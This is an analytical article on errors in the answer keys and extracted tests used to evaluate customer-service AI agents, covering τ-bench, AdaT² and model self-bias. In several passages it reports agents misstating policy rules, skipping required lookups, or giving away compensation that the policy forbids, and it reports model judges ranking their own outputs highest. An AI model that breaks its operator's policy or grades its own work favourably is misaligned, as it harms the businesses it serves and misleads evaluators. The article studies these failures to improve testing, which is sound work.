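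Even so, the results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in everyday use. The researchers ran only valid tests related to the rewritten passage, and a tester who can't see the policy would not be able to pick those out. She would have to run the whole suite and sort through failures caused by bad tests.

### Does the agent obey its policy?

The grounding check shows that the agent said something but not whether what it said was right, so it doesn't test AdaT²'s assumption that the agent mostly complies with its policy.

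Other research suggests that agents misstate their policies fairly often. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 judge conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ³-bench. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which everything the agent said about the policy was accurate, and the percentage in which its actions complied with the policy.

| Agent model | Retail: accurate | Retail: complied | Airline: accurate | Airline: complied |
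|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 91 | 88 | 84 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 80 | 73 | 81 | 77 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 66 | 50 | 49 | 36 |

The share of wrong rules is lower than the table might suggest, because these models are older than the one in the AdaT² experiments and a single wrong claim makes a whole conversation count as wrong. At GPT-5's airline rate, about three of 24 exploratory conversations would contain a misstated rule, and at Mistral's rate, 12 would. In five of the six comparisons, though, the agents' statements were more reliable than their actions, which favours extracting rules from what agents say.

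One of the errors Cao and colleagues found shows how a false rule could get through. Kimi-K2-Thinking told an airline customer about a "48-hour free cancellation window", but the policy's limit is 24 hours. If AdaT² had explored this agent, the extractor could have written a statement about free cancellation within 48 hours, and the grounding check would have approved it because the agent did say so. Ranking by confidence might not have helped either, since the rule sounds plausible. In the retail experiment, the ranking couldn't have excluded anything, because only 126 statements were left and AdaT² attempted a plain test for each one.

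An agent can also skip a step without saying anything false. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which presents a method for keeping agents to their policies, reports how often an ordinary ReAct agent made changes without a lookup that the policy requires. Among runs that ended with the right result, the agent skipped a required lookup for 25.4% of changes in the airline domain and 47.6% in retail. These figures depend on a fixed set of checks that determine which lookups are necessary. A tester who sees only the messages may not notice a missing lookup, so AdaT² is more likely to miss the rule than to learn a wrong one.

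The expert confirmed only 12 faults in roughly 970 runs of AdaT²'s valid tests, which seems to support the assumption, but this count leaves out any test in which AdaT² copied a rule the agent had misstated, because the auditor would label that test invalid. Between 12% and 26% of AdaT²'s tests were invalid, and Lin and colleagues don't report how many of those came from a false reply.

The seeded faults don't settle the question either, because the researchers extracted the statements from the original agents and introduced the faults afterwards. A more direct test would explore one of the faulty airline agents from the start and count how many of the resulting tests require the rewritten rule.

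## τ-bench: wrong expected actions and their correction

τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents from the software company Sierra. Its tasks don't come from conversations, since people wrote them. It is included here because each task, like an extracted test, compares an agent with recorded expected actions, and because people have since checked those actions one by one. Developers also rely on the benchmark. The reports on GPT-5, Claude 4, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 all used it.

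### How Sierra made the tasks

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* in three stages. People first designed the databases, tools and policies for an online shop and an airline, keeping them as simple as they could. GPT-4 then wrote code that filled the databases with invented entries, such as 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and people fixed small bugs in the code. Finally, people wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

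Each task has an instruction and an answer key, both hidden from the agent. The instruction specifies which customer a language model should play and what that customer wants. The key lists the changes a correct agent would make to the database and, in some tasks, facts the agent must tell the customer.

This only works if each task has exactly one right outcome. If the instruction doesn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time, and the final database will vary. The task writers therefore ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each draft, read the conversation, and made the instruction more precise, repeating this until they saw no ambiguity. They could write the key by copying the agent's actions from a run and editing them, which was easier than starting from scratch. This comes close to extracting a test from a trace, although the paper doesn't report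 how many keys began as copies.

The τ-bench paper also describes running every retail task more than 40 times and examining those that GPT-4 Turbo rarely or never passed. This can expose a wrong answer key that the agent never matches. It would miss a key that contains the agent's own usual mistake, because the agent would keep passing. The paper doesn't describe a similar check for the airline domain.

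### Scoring the final database

After the conversation, a program calculates the score as

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the key produces, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required facts.

In one retail task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. She prefers the option that saves her more money but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". Because the agent can look things up in any order and phrase its replies freely, the test avoids the false alarms that come from comparing sentences, as ALMITA does.

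However, a pass doesn't show that the agent followed the policy. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break a rule and still pass.

Some tasks require no change to the database, for instance because the agent should refuse a request. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building automatic checks for agent tasks, counts 24 such tasks in the airline domain of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. On these tasks, the check can't distinguish a correct agent from one that does nothing.

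### Errors in the keys

Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o runs in the retail domain and found that four came from typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they fixed. They attributed the other 36 to the agent.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon later found many more errors when they reviewed every τ-bench task by hand. They did this to properly measure the benefit of their method, which makes an agent ask the customer before it changes the database. Their paper, *SABER*, lists corrections to the expected actions of 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks.

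Researchers at Princeton also publish a list of τ-bench results, and Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known issues in 24 of the 50 tasks. This isn't a second audit, because the Princeton team took the figure from Cuadron and colleagues. (It also has nothing to do with the 24 tasks in *Veritas*.) Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the kinds of error:

- wrong values, such as the wrong passenger details
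- actions that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that the customer isn't allowed to cancel
- ambiguous or incomplete requests
- dates in the past, which make the requested action impossible.

*SABER* corrected several kinds of error in the keys. One key had the agent book seats for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, although the instruction named Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson. Five keys had the agent cancel a reservation before it had checked whether the reservation was eligible or before the customer had decided. Three keys were empty even though the agent should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight, so an agent that did nothing would have passed.

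Not every correction affects the score. In eight of the 18 retail tasks, the team only replaced or removed a lookup or calculation, or allowed independent steps in a different order, which shouldn't change the final database. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors limited scores to roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail, so a correct agent couldn't pass about 15 airline tasks and nine retail tasks. The figure of 24 out of 50 therefore overstates how many airline tasks a correct agent would fail, though 15 out of 50 is still a large share.

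Errors are about three times as common in the airline keys as in the retail keys. The repeated runs in the retail domain may partly explain the difference, but the airline's policy is also more complicated, with separate rules for baggage, cabin classes and membership levels.

The instructions also lacked detail in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. In one case, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one of them. A correct agent would pass or fail depending on which card the simulated customer picks.

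### Failing the correct agent

In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel his reservation. The policy allows the agent to issue a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation. The task's expected actions nevertheless included issuing a $150 certificate.

Because the answer key was wrong, an agent that followed the policy and left the database unchanged failed, while one that gave in to the complaint and sent exactly $150 passed. A developer who used this task to choose between the two would have picked the agent that gives away money. A second task had the same error with a $50 certificate.

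A wrong key can also fail nearly every agent. In a retail task about the same order as Mei Davis's water bottle, the customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version, but the key listed an exchange of item 8069050545 for itself. The policy requires a different version, which here was item 3609437808. Few agents would exchange an item for itself, so this key mostly lowered all agents' scores without favouring any of them.

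Wrong keys affect other measurements too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked agents after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded. If an agent solves a task, says so confidently, and then fails because of the key, it looks overconfident. The researchers measured calibration, which is 1 when an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. On Princeton's two lists, the average calibration of the 13 agents is 0.54 with all 50 tasks and 0.68 with the 26 that remain after removing the flawed ones. (The averages are calculated from the printed values.)

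Consistency across repeated runs didn't reliably improve. This makes sense because an agent that fails all five runs of a task against a wrong answer key already counts as perfectly consistent.

### Scores before and after correction

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, clarified the instructions, and published the result as τ-Bench Verified. They then ran the same three models on both versions. These are the percentages of tasks passed, averaged over three runs, without the paper's own method:

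| Model | Airline: original | Airline: corrected | Retail: original | Retail: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. The original ranking was weak evidence of which model was better, because GPT-5 and Claude were only nine passes apart in 150 runs. The bigger problem is that three models looked about equally good on the original tasks, although two of them were clearly better than the third.

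The new keys don't explain the whole increase. If the errors limited scores to about 70%, correcting them could add at most about 30 points, but GPT-5 gained 33.6. The clearer instructions probably contributed, but the paper doesn't test the two changes separately. The corrected airline scores fit 49 tasks better than 50 (116 passes in 147 runs is 78.9%), so they may omit one task.

The correction also changed how much the paper's own method appeared to help. With GPT-5, the method added 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but only 3.1 on the corrected ones. The paper's table shows larger gains on the corrected version in only four of the six comparisons, although Cuadron and colleagues write that the gains are consistently larger there.

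Princeton removed the flawed tasks instead of repairing them. Its best score rose from 58.8% on all 50 tasks to 83.1% on the remaining 26, and the average over 13 agents rose from 44% to 62%. Assuming both lists contain the same agents, they passed about 25% of their runs on the 24 removed tasks. Some of these passes are probably fair, since some of the errors don't affect the score, but in others the agent may have broken the policy. The removed tasks could also be harder, so wrong expected actions may not explain the whole difference between 25% and 62%.

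Removing tasks is simpler than repairing them and can't introduce new mistakes. But with only 26 tasks left, each one counts for almost 4% of the score, and the benchmark no longer covers whatever the 24 removed tasks were meant to test.

Errors like these become more serious as agents improve. In 2024, the best agent passed 35.2% of the airline tasks, so a limit of 70% was hardly noticeable. The 30 points lost to the errors would have been just under half of its failures. For the agent that scored 58.8% on Princeton's list, they would be almost three quarters, so someone reading its failures to find out what to improve would mostly find mistakes in the benchmark.

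### Corrections can be wrong too

Corrected keys are also human judgments, and a few in *SABER* are debatable. In one airline task, a customer has two flights on the same day, and the original key included cancelling one of them. Cuadron and colleagues removed the cancellation because the agent should first confirm which flight the customer means. But the program compares databases only at the end of the conversation, so an agent that asks and then cancels the right flight would fail the new key, unless the revised instruction keeps the customer from going ahead with the cancellation.

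In another task, they added a cancellation because the customer says somebody already approved it by phone. Elsewhere in the same list, they require the agent to check that a reservation is eligible before cancelling it. If the reservation wasn't eligible, the new key rewards an agent for believing an unverified claim.

Sierra left the airline and retail errors in place when it released τ²-bench in June 2025, according to Cuadron and colleagues. It corrected tasks in the next version, τ³-bench. Victor Barres, the first author of the τ²-bench paper, dates that version to 18 March 2026, 21 months after the release of the original τ-bench. In its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, Sierra credits many of the fixes to Amazon's audit and others to outside contributors, including Anthropic. It says the changes correct wrong expected actions and clear up ambiguities in the airline, retail and telecom tasks,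 and make the scoring match the policies more closely.

The announcement doesn't include the number of fixes or the same agents' scores before and after them. The documentation for EvalScope, a separate tool for running benchmarks, reports more than 75 fixes, but it lists banking where Sierra lists telecom. Lin and colleagues took the agents for their AgentEval and AdaT² experiments from this corrected version.

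The number of remaining errors is unclear. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 rate the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench from 1 to 10 on how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and how well it fits the policy. The four averages lie between 3.5 and 5.3, about as low as those for tasks that much weaker models had generated. But the τ³-bench tasks typically state only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and the judges also marked tasks down for omitting steps that the policy requires. A low rating may therefore mean only that the expected behaviour is stated briefly. The judges also disagreed about which fit was worse, with Claude rating the fit with the request lower and GPT-5.4 the fit with the policy.

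## How an error in a conversation reaches its tests

Many of τ-bench's answer keys were wrong, even though the people who wrote them could consult the policy. Most of the other methods take their labels from less direct sources, and each source tends to produce a different kind of error.

| Case | Where the label comes from | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| ALMITA | The next message in a conversation that GPT-4 wrote | An invented rule, or one acceptable reply treated as the only one |
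| Recorded conversations | The reply that an earlier version of the agent gave | A recorded mistake |
| Deployment simulation | A grading prompt, which a language model applies | A grader's error |
| AgentEval | Criteria that a language model writes from the agent's replies | A recorded mistake, such as a wrong price, or an invented requirement |
| AdaT² | A rule that the agent stated, or another of its replies | A policy that the agent misread |
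| τ-bench | Actions that people worked out from the policy | A policy that the task writers misread |

These errors harm different agents. A label that accepts only one of several good replies fails any agent that gives another. A recorded mistake fails the agents that don't repeat it. A grader's error isn't tied to a particular conversation. If the shop's grading prompt gave the limit as seven days instead of ten, the grader would miss every refund offered on the eighth or ninth day, whichever agent offered it.

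### One wrong reply, eight tests

When a program cuts a conversation into tests, a mistake in one reply also ends up in the history of every later test. Suppose the customer's lamp had left the shop only eight days before she complained. The agent overlooks this and offers her a refund anyway, and she goes on to ask about a second order. The conversation gives eight tests:

| Test | Last step before the cut | Label | Is the label right? |
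|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She writes that her order never came | Ask for the order number | Yes |
| 2 | She gives the number, 4417 | Look up 4417 | Yes |
| 3 | The record gives a dispatch date eight days ago | Offer a replacement or a refund | No, she has to wait two more days |
| 4 | She chooses the refund | Refund 4417 | No, unless the shop honours mistaken offers |
| 5 | The refund tool returns "success" | Confirm the refund of 38 dollars | Yes |
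| 6 | She asks when the money will arrive | State how long refunds take | Yes |
| 7 | She asks about order 5120 | Look up 5120 | Yes |
| 8 | The record gives tomorrow as the delivery date | Tell her that it arrives tomorrow | Yes |

The mistake is the label of test 3 and part of the prefix in tests 4 to 8. Those five tests remain usable if their labels are right for the conversation as it now stands, mistake included. Tests 7 and 8 meet this condition because the second order has nothing to do with the lamp. Tests 5 and 6 do depend on the mistake, but the refund has gone through, so it is correct to confirm it and to say when the money will arrive. (An agent that also admitted the error in test 5 should pass too, which a strict comparison with the label might not allow.)

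Test 4 is the difficult one because the ten-day rule forbids a refund that the shop has just offered and the customer has accepted. Someone has to decide what a correct agent would do next. If the answer is to apologise and withdraw the offer, the developer can rewrite the label and use test 4 to check whether the agent recovers from an error. This works only if the prefix includes the tool result with the dispatch date, because the agent under test can't otherwise tell that the offer was wrong.

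Even with correct labels, tests 4 to 8 measure how an agent behaves after a mistake it might not have made itself. This can matter a great deal, since about 60% of verdicts changed when Chen and colleagues swapped one model's history for another's. Reporting such tests separately would be sensible.

The mistake therefore produces one or two wrong labels in this conversation. It would produce more in a conversation where the agent went on to apply the same wrong limit to other orders. For this reason, a count of bad conversations says little about the share of bad labels. The annotators of Arcadinho and colleagues rejected 25 of ALMITA's 217 conversations, or 11.5%. Had those 25 stayed in, with one wrong label each, only about 1.6% of all labels would have been wrong. Had every label in them been wrong, the figure would have been 11.5%. (This estimate is not in the paper. It uses the average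 of 7.4 tests per conversation and assumes that each rejected conversation had at least one wrong label.)

A mistake made before a conversation is generated can affect more tests than a mistake in the conversation itself. ALMITA has about 11 conversations for each conversation graph, so a wrong time limit in one graph could become a label in several of those conversations.

AdaT² doesn't cut conversations, but a false reply can still affect tests that started from other statements, because a transformed test can take its label from any of the agent's replies. For example, a false reply about refunds could supply the label for a test that started from a correct statement about cancellations.

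### What wrong labels do to a score

Let e be the share of tests with a wrong label, and a the agent's accuracy on the tests with correct labels. On the tests with wrong labels, the agent passes only when it reproduces the wrong label, which it does with frequency q. Its score is then

s = (1 − e)a + eq.

In a hypothetical example, 12% of the labels are wrong. Agent A is better than agent B, but agent B tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the labels.

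| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correct labels (a) | 92% | 88% |
| Wrong labels reproduced (q) | 5% | 60% |
| Points from correct labels (0.88 × a) | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| Points from wrong labels (0.12 × q) | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Score | 81.6% | 84.6% |

Agent B scores three points higher than A, although it is four points less accurate where the labels are correct. Its real deficit is probably larger, because an agent that reproduces a wrong label gives a wrong answer. If someone corrected all the labels, B would score at most 82.2% and A at most 92.4%. These maximums assume that each agent was right every time it disagreed with a wrong label.

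B overtakes A when

q_B − q_A > (a_A − a_B) × (1 − e)/e.

With 12% wrong labels and a four-point difference in accuracy, B has to reproduce the wrong labels about 29 points more often than A to score as high as A. Here the difference is 55 points, so the two agents would score the same with only 6.8% wrong labels. The closer two agents are in accuracy, the smaller the difference in how often they reproduce wrong labels that can reverse their order. This is a problem for regression testing, where developers usually compare versions that are nearly equally good.

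The formula also gives the best score for an agent that never makes a mistake, which is 1 − e (with a = 1 and q = 0), or 88% in the example. τ-bench's wrong keys limited airline scores in the same way, to roughly 70%.

Flawed prefixes and overly narrow labels are not fully captured by e. When a test has a mistake in its history but a correct label, the mistake affects the score through a, since the agent may find that history harder to handle. A label that accepts only one of several good replies also lowers a, except for agents that phrase things the way the generator does.

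### Why a correct ranking can hide wrong labels

If all agents reproduce wrong labels equally often, the more accurate agent still scores higher. The term eq is the same for all of them, so the difference between two scores is (1 − e) times the difference in accuracy. If B also had a q of 5%, it would score 78.0% and A would score 81.6%.

This holds even when half of the labels are wrong. A would score 48.5% and B 46.5%, so they would be in the right order, but both scores would be more than 40 points too low. Across a larger group of agents with the same q, the correlation between score and accuracy would be exactly 1, because each agent's score is its accuracy multiplied by the same constant, plus a second constant.

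Leaving aside the problems with the scores, ALMITA's correlation of 0.98 between the filtered and unfiltered tests suggests only that wrong labels didn't favour some of the six agents much more than others, or that they did so similarly in both sets. It therefore can't show that the unfiltered labels are mostly right.

This correlation may be enough for a developer choosing between two models, since she only needs to rank them correctly. It isn't enough for deciding whether an agent is good enough to release, because that depends on the agent's actual accuracy. Wrong labels also make it harder to choose between models, because they shrink the measured difference between them. If half the labels are wrong, she needs roughly four times as many tests to detect the same difference in accuracy.

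### Models tested on their own questions

In practice, q differs between models. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in maths and language understanding, then gave every model every test. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, so a model that scored 80% where the reference models averaged 75% would get a ratio of 1.07. A model's self-bias is its ratio on its own tests minus its ratio on tests written by people.

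The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. This means a model that scored exactly average on the human-written maths questions would typically score about 10% above average on its own questions.

The researchers then looked for the cause by changing one ingredient at a time:

| What the model contributed | Bias, maths | Bias, language |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
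| The choice of questions, with o3-mini supplying the wording and labels | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The labels of human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Most of the advantage comes from wrong labels. A model that labels a question wrongly tends to give the same wrong answer when it takes the test, so its q is high on its own tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in maths and 80% in language understanding to this. These are percentages of the sum of the three effects, which is larger than the total bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 in maths). The effects must overlap somehow, so the percentages are approximate, but wrong labels are clearly the largest factor.

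The 12% of wrong labels in the example is realistic for this kind of test. When o3-mini checked the labels, it marked an average of 87.7% as correct, ranging from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B.

Combining tests from several models removed most of the bias. Yuan and colleagues first had the models improve their tests, partly by revising each label after seeing the other models' answers. This reduced the self-bias in maths only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests of different models reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the less biased models reduced it to 0.014.

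Label accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. This fits the formula. A mixed set contains the mistakes of several models, and no single model reproduces most of them, so q becomes more equal across models. More than a tenth of the labels are still wrong, so the ranking improves much more than the level of the scores. Writing more tests isn't a substitute for mixing them. In a simple mixture, self-bias stayed at about 0.02 when the number of questions per subtask rose from 50 to 200.

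These experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and single questions with definite answers. The comparison with human-written tests is also imperfect, because some models had probably seen the public questions during training. This would raise their scores on the human-written tests and make their self-bias seem smaller than it is.

### Models as both author and judge

A model can also favour itself when a test has no labels. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote texts in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated each text into English, and the model that had written the text judged the translations without a reference translation. The table gives the average rank of each model's translations, and lower is better.

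| Author and judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. To measure this, the researchers took the rank a model gave itself and subtracted the average rank the other two gave it, so a negative number means the model ranked itself higher than the others did. They also scored the translations with an independent metric to separate writing from judging.

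| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, metric judges | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and judges | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

GPT-4.1's advantage came mostly from texts that suited it, while Claude's came mostly from its own judging. The two effects don't simply add up, because GPT-4.1 favoured itself more when it judged translations of human-written texts (−0.44) than when it also wrote the texts. Claude's results do fit Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the effects compound.

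Customer-support tests are more often in English than in Bemba, and the bias should be weaker in English. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the narrow, repetitive way each model writes in a language it knows poorly. They describe the bias as near zero for open-ended requests in English and Korean. This is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still had a bias of about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba (−0.22).

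The bias did little harm when the three models ranked much weaker open models, apart from GPT-4.1's preference for Qwen3-32B. As in the formula, a large difference in quality is hard for bias to reverse.

### Related models

Both studies tested whether a model favours itself, not whether it favours other models from the same developer (its family). There is some evidence of family bias in judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a paper on panels of judges, reports that Pombal and colleagues (2026) found that judges prefer models of their own family even when grading against a rubric. This preference isn't necessarily a bias, because those models may have given better answers. Researchers can distinguish bias from a real difference in quality by using tasks whose answers they can verify.

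Lin and colleagues dealt with this risk in opposite ways in their two papers. For AgentEval, they chose an auditor from a different model family than the tester, to avoid what they call self-audit bias. For AdaT², they used GPT-6 models as both generator and auditor. An expert then labelled 60 airline tests as explicitly valid, valid only through general knowledge, or invalid. The GPT-6 auditor's labels matched the expert's on 85% of them, compared with 65% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 67% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

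If the auditor had approved everything written by the model from its own family, it would probably have agreed with the expert less often than the auditors from other families did. But the sample is small, the expert was one of the researchers, and GPT-6.1 Sol may be better at this task, so the result doesn't rule out a bias toward models of the same family. Still, it suggests that choosing an auditor from another family can lose more in accuracy than it gains in independence.

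The family relationship is hard to avoid with recorded conversations, because the labels come from an earlier version of the agent. If the new version runs on a newer model from the same developer, it may well repeat some of the old mistakes, which would make its q high. A competitor's model that avoids those mistakes would fail the tests built on them. No experiment here measured the size of this effect, but a company that used its old conversations to decide whether to switch suppliers could end up with a test set that favours its current one.

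## Checking extracted tests

Wrong tests are common even in published benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated auditor that examined tasks from 168 benchmarks and found critical problems, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answers, in over 25.7% of them. A team that extracts its own tests can check for such errors in six ways. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort, so that people don't review tests a program could have rejected.

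| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on format and facts | Tools or order numbers that don't exist | Well-formed labels that break the policy |
| Comparison with the written policy | A refund offered after eight days when the limit is ten | Mistakes in the policy itself |
| Independent human review | Ambiguous requests and labels that are too narrow | Errors outside the sample, or that all reviewers make |
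| Auditor from another model family | Many of the same errors, in every test | Errors that models of different families share |
| Review of tests that strong agents fail | Labels that reject good behaviour | Labels that accept bad behaviour |
| Seeded faults | Rules that the tests neglect | Wrong labels |

### Facts, then policy

In the test where the customer's lamp left the shop eight days ago, the label incorrectly requires the agent to offer a refund. The test still passes when a program checks that order 4417 exists, that the dispatch date matches the database, and that the label has the right format.

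Such checks are still useful because generators often assume facts that aren't true. Lin and colleagues' AgentEval had the auditor look up every record that a test named and compare its values with the database. This check requires access to the database. The banking agent had the lowest share of valid boundary tests (89%), partly because some tests assumed records or account states that the database didn't contain.

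Next, a reviewer should find the passage in the policy that supports each label. This check shows that the refund after eight days breaks the ten-day rule. The reviewer should also ask whether the label would fail any other reply that the policy allows. This catches labels that are right but too narrow, such as one that requires the agent to repeat the ten-day rule before offering a refund.

A label can also agree with a written source that is wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) audits tests in which an agent turns a question into a database query in SQL. One question in the benchmark BIRD asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. A note attached to the question equates these grades with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten, and the reference query follows the note. A reviewer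 who compared the query only with the note would approve it.

### Reviewers who work separately

ALMITA's two annotators reviewed each item independently before they discussed it. An audit of ELT-Bench, a data-engineering benchmark, suggests why independent review matters. In this benchmark, an agent loads data into a warehouse and derives new tables from it, and a program compares each column with a stored answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined 660 columns where one agent's output didn't match the stored answer. Claude Opus 4.5 investigated each mismatch by writing and running queries to try to reproduce the stored answer, and succeeded for 630 columns. A data engineer then read all of Claude's reports and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

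Three annotators later classified 50 of these columns, with 94.7% agreement on who was at fault. But they all worked from the model's reports, so a convincing report with a wrong diagnosis could have misled all three.

Agreement was much lower when people wrote their own queries. Three engineers did this for 30 columns whose stored answers seemed impossible to derive from the task, without seeing those answers or the ones the auditor proposed. On average, two engineers got the same result for 57.8% of the columns, and an engineer's result matched the auditor's for only 36.7%. These columns were unusually difficult, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 94.7%. Still, the low agreement gave Zanoli and colleagues good reason to remove the 30 columns instead of adopting the auditor's answers.

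The shop could similarly show two reviewers the policy and the prefix, without the label, and ask what a correct agent would do next. If their answers differ, either one reviewer has made a mistake or the test allows more than one good response.

### How many tests to read

Human review usually covers only a sample. If a team draws 100 tests independently and 8 of them have wrong labels, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 15%. In a set of 1,420 tests, that is about 60 to 210 wrong labels.

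It is more practical to sample whole conversations. A reviewer then reads each history once for all of its tests and can see where a mistake affects later ones. But errors cluster by conversation, so seven tests from one conversation tell her less about the whole set than seven tests from different conversations. The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tests per conversation. The correlation ρ is 0 if errors in the same conversation are unrelated, and 1 if its labels are always all right or all wrong. When conversations differ in length, the average is a reasonable value for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would carry the same information.

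ALMITA has 7.4 tests per conversation. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 6.4 × 0.3 = 2.92, and the 1,420 tests carry the information of about 490 independent ones. The result depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | 1,420 tests count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,420 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 866 |
| 0.3 | 2.92 | 486 |
| 0.6 | 4.84 | 293 |
| 1 | 7.40 | 192 |

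The ALMITA paper doesn't report this correlation. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Those data are very different from customer-support tests, but they suggest that 0.3 is not an unreasonable value.

Fourteen whole conversations contain about 104 tests, but at a correlation of 0.3 they give about as much precision as 35 independent tests. If 8% of their labels are wrong, the interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 22%. A reviewer would need about 40 conversations to match the precision of 100 independent tests. She could also draw one test from each of 100 conversations, but she would have to read 100 histories.

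Errors can also cluster by procedure. ALMITA's 1,420 tests come from only 18 procedures, about 79 tests each. Even if the correlation between errors in the same procedure were only 0.1, the full set would give about as much information as 160 independent tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the same problem for prompts that share a template. A team with a set like ALMITA should therefore check all the procedures and their graphs before it samples any conversations.

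Clustering also makes an agent's score less certain. In the examples in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), correcting for clustering made the standard error up to three times as large. Comparing two agents is easier if both take the same tests, because a difficult conversation tends to lower both scores. The team can then calculate the difference in scores within each conversation and average the differences.

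### How reliable are auditors?

An auditor can read every test, so its main limitation is accuracy. Lin and colleagues chose GPT-6.1 Sol as the auditor, and it matched the expert on 85% of validity labels on the airline tests for AdaT², compared with 65% and 67% for the two auditors from other model families. With only 60 tests, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.1 Sol is about 74% to 92%.

The two lower figures are worse than they sound. There were three possible labels, and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled most of the airline tests explicitly valid. Going by its labels for the full suites, about 74% of the tests in such a sample would be explicitly valid. A program that gave every test this label might therefore have agreed with the expert more often than either of the other two auditors did. (This is a rough estimate, since the paper doesn't report how often the expert used each label.)

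The auditors also judged whether the agent had behaved correctly in 37 test runs. All three reached 99.4% agreement with the expert, but this figure gives great weight to runs that passed. Of the seven runs that failed, they agreed with the expert on only five. All three reported a real fault in the remaining two, where the expert saw one false alarm and one inconclusive result, so a second opinion from another model family would not have caught either mistake.

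Lin and colleagues chose the auditor for AgentEval by a different measure, its agreement with an expert. Each candidate model read 26 airline tests and listed which of 39 documented behaviours the tests covered. The researchers then divided the number of behaviours on both the model's list and the expert's list by the number on at least one of them. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 0.94.

The printed figures imply that GLM-5.2 and the expert each listed 32 behaviours, 31 of them the same. Two other candidates, each with an overlap of 0.91, listed all the expert's behaviours and three more. The choice therefore depended on very few behaviours. The comparison also measured only coverage, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 can recognise a wrong label. The auditor later reported real faults in 150 test runs, and people confirmed only 86 of those runs (57%) as faulty.

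In the larger text-to-SQL audit, Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the auditor and let it query the database to check for possible errors. People then checked every example it flagged and looked for similar errors in others. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. They confirmed 83% of o3's flags in BIRD Mini-Dev and 89% in Spider 2.0-Snow. In BIRD Mini-Dev, o3 also found 138 of the 161 errors that SQL experts at the company Arcwise had reported earlier.

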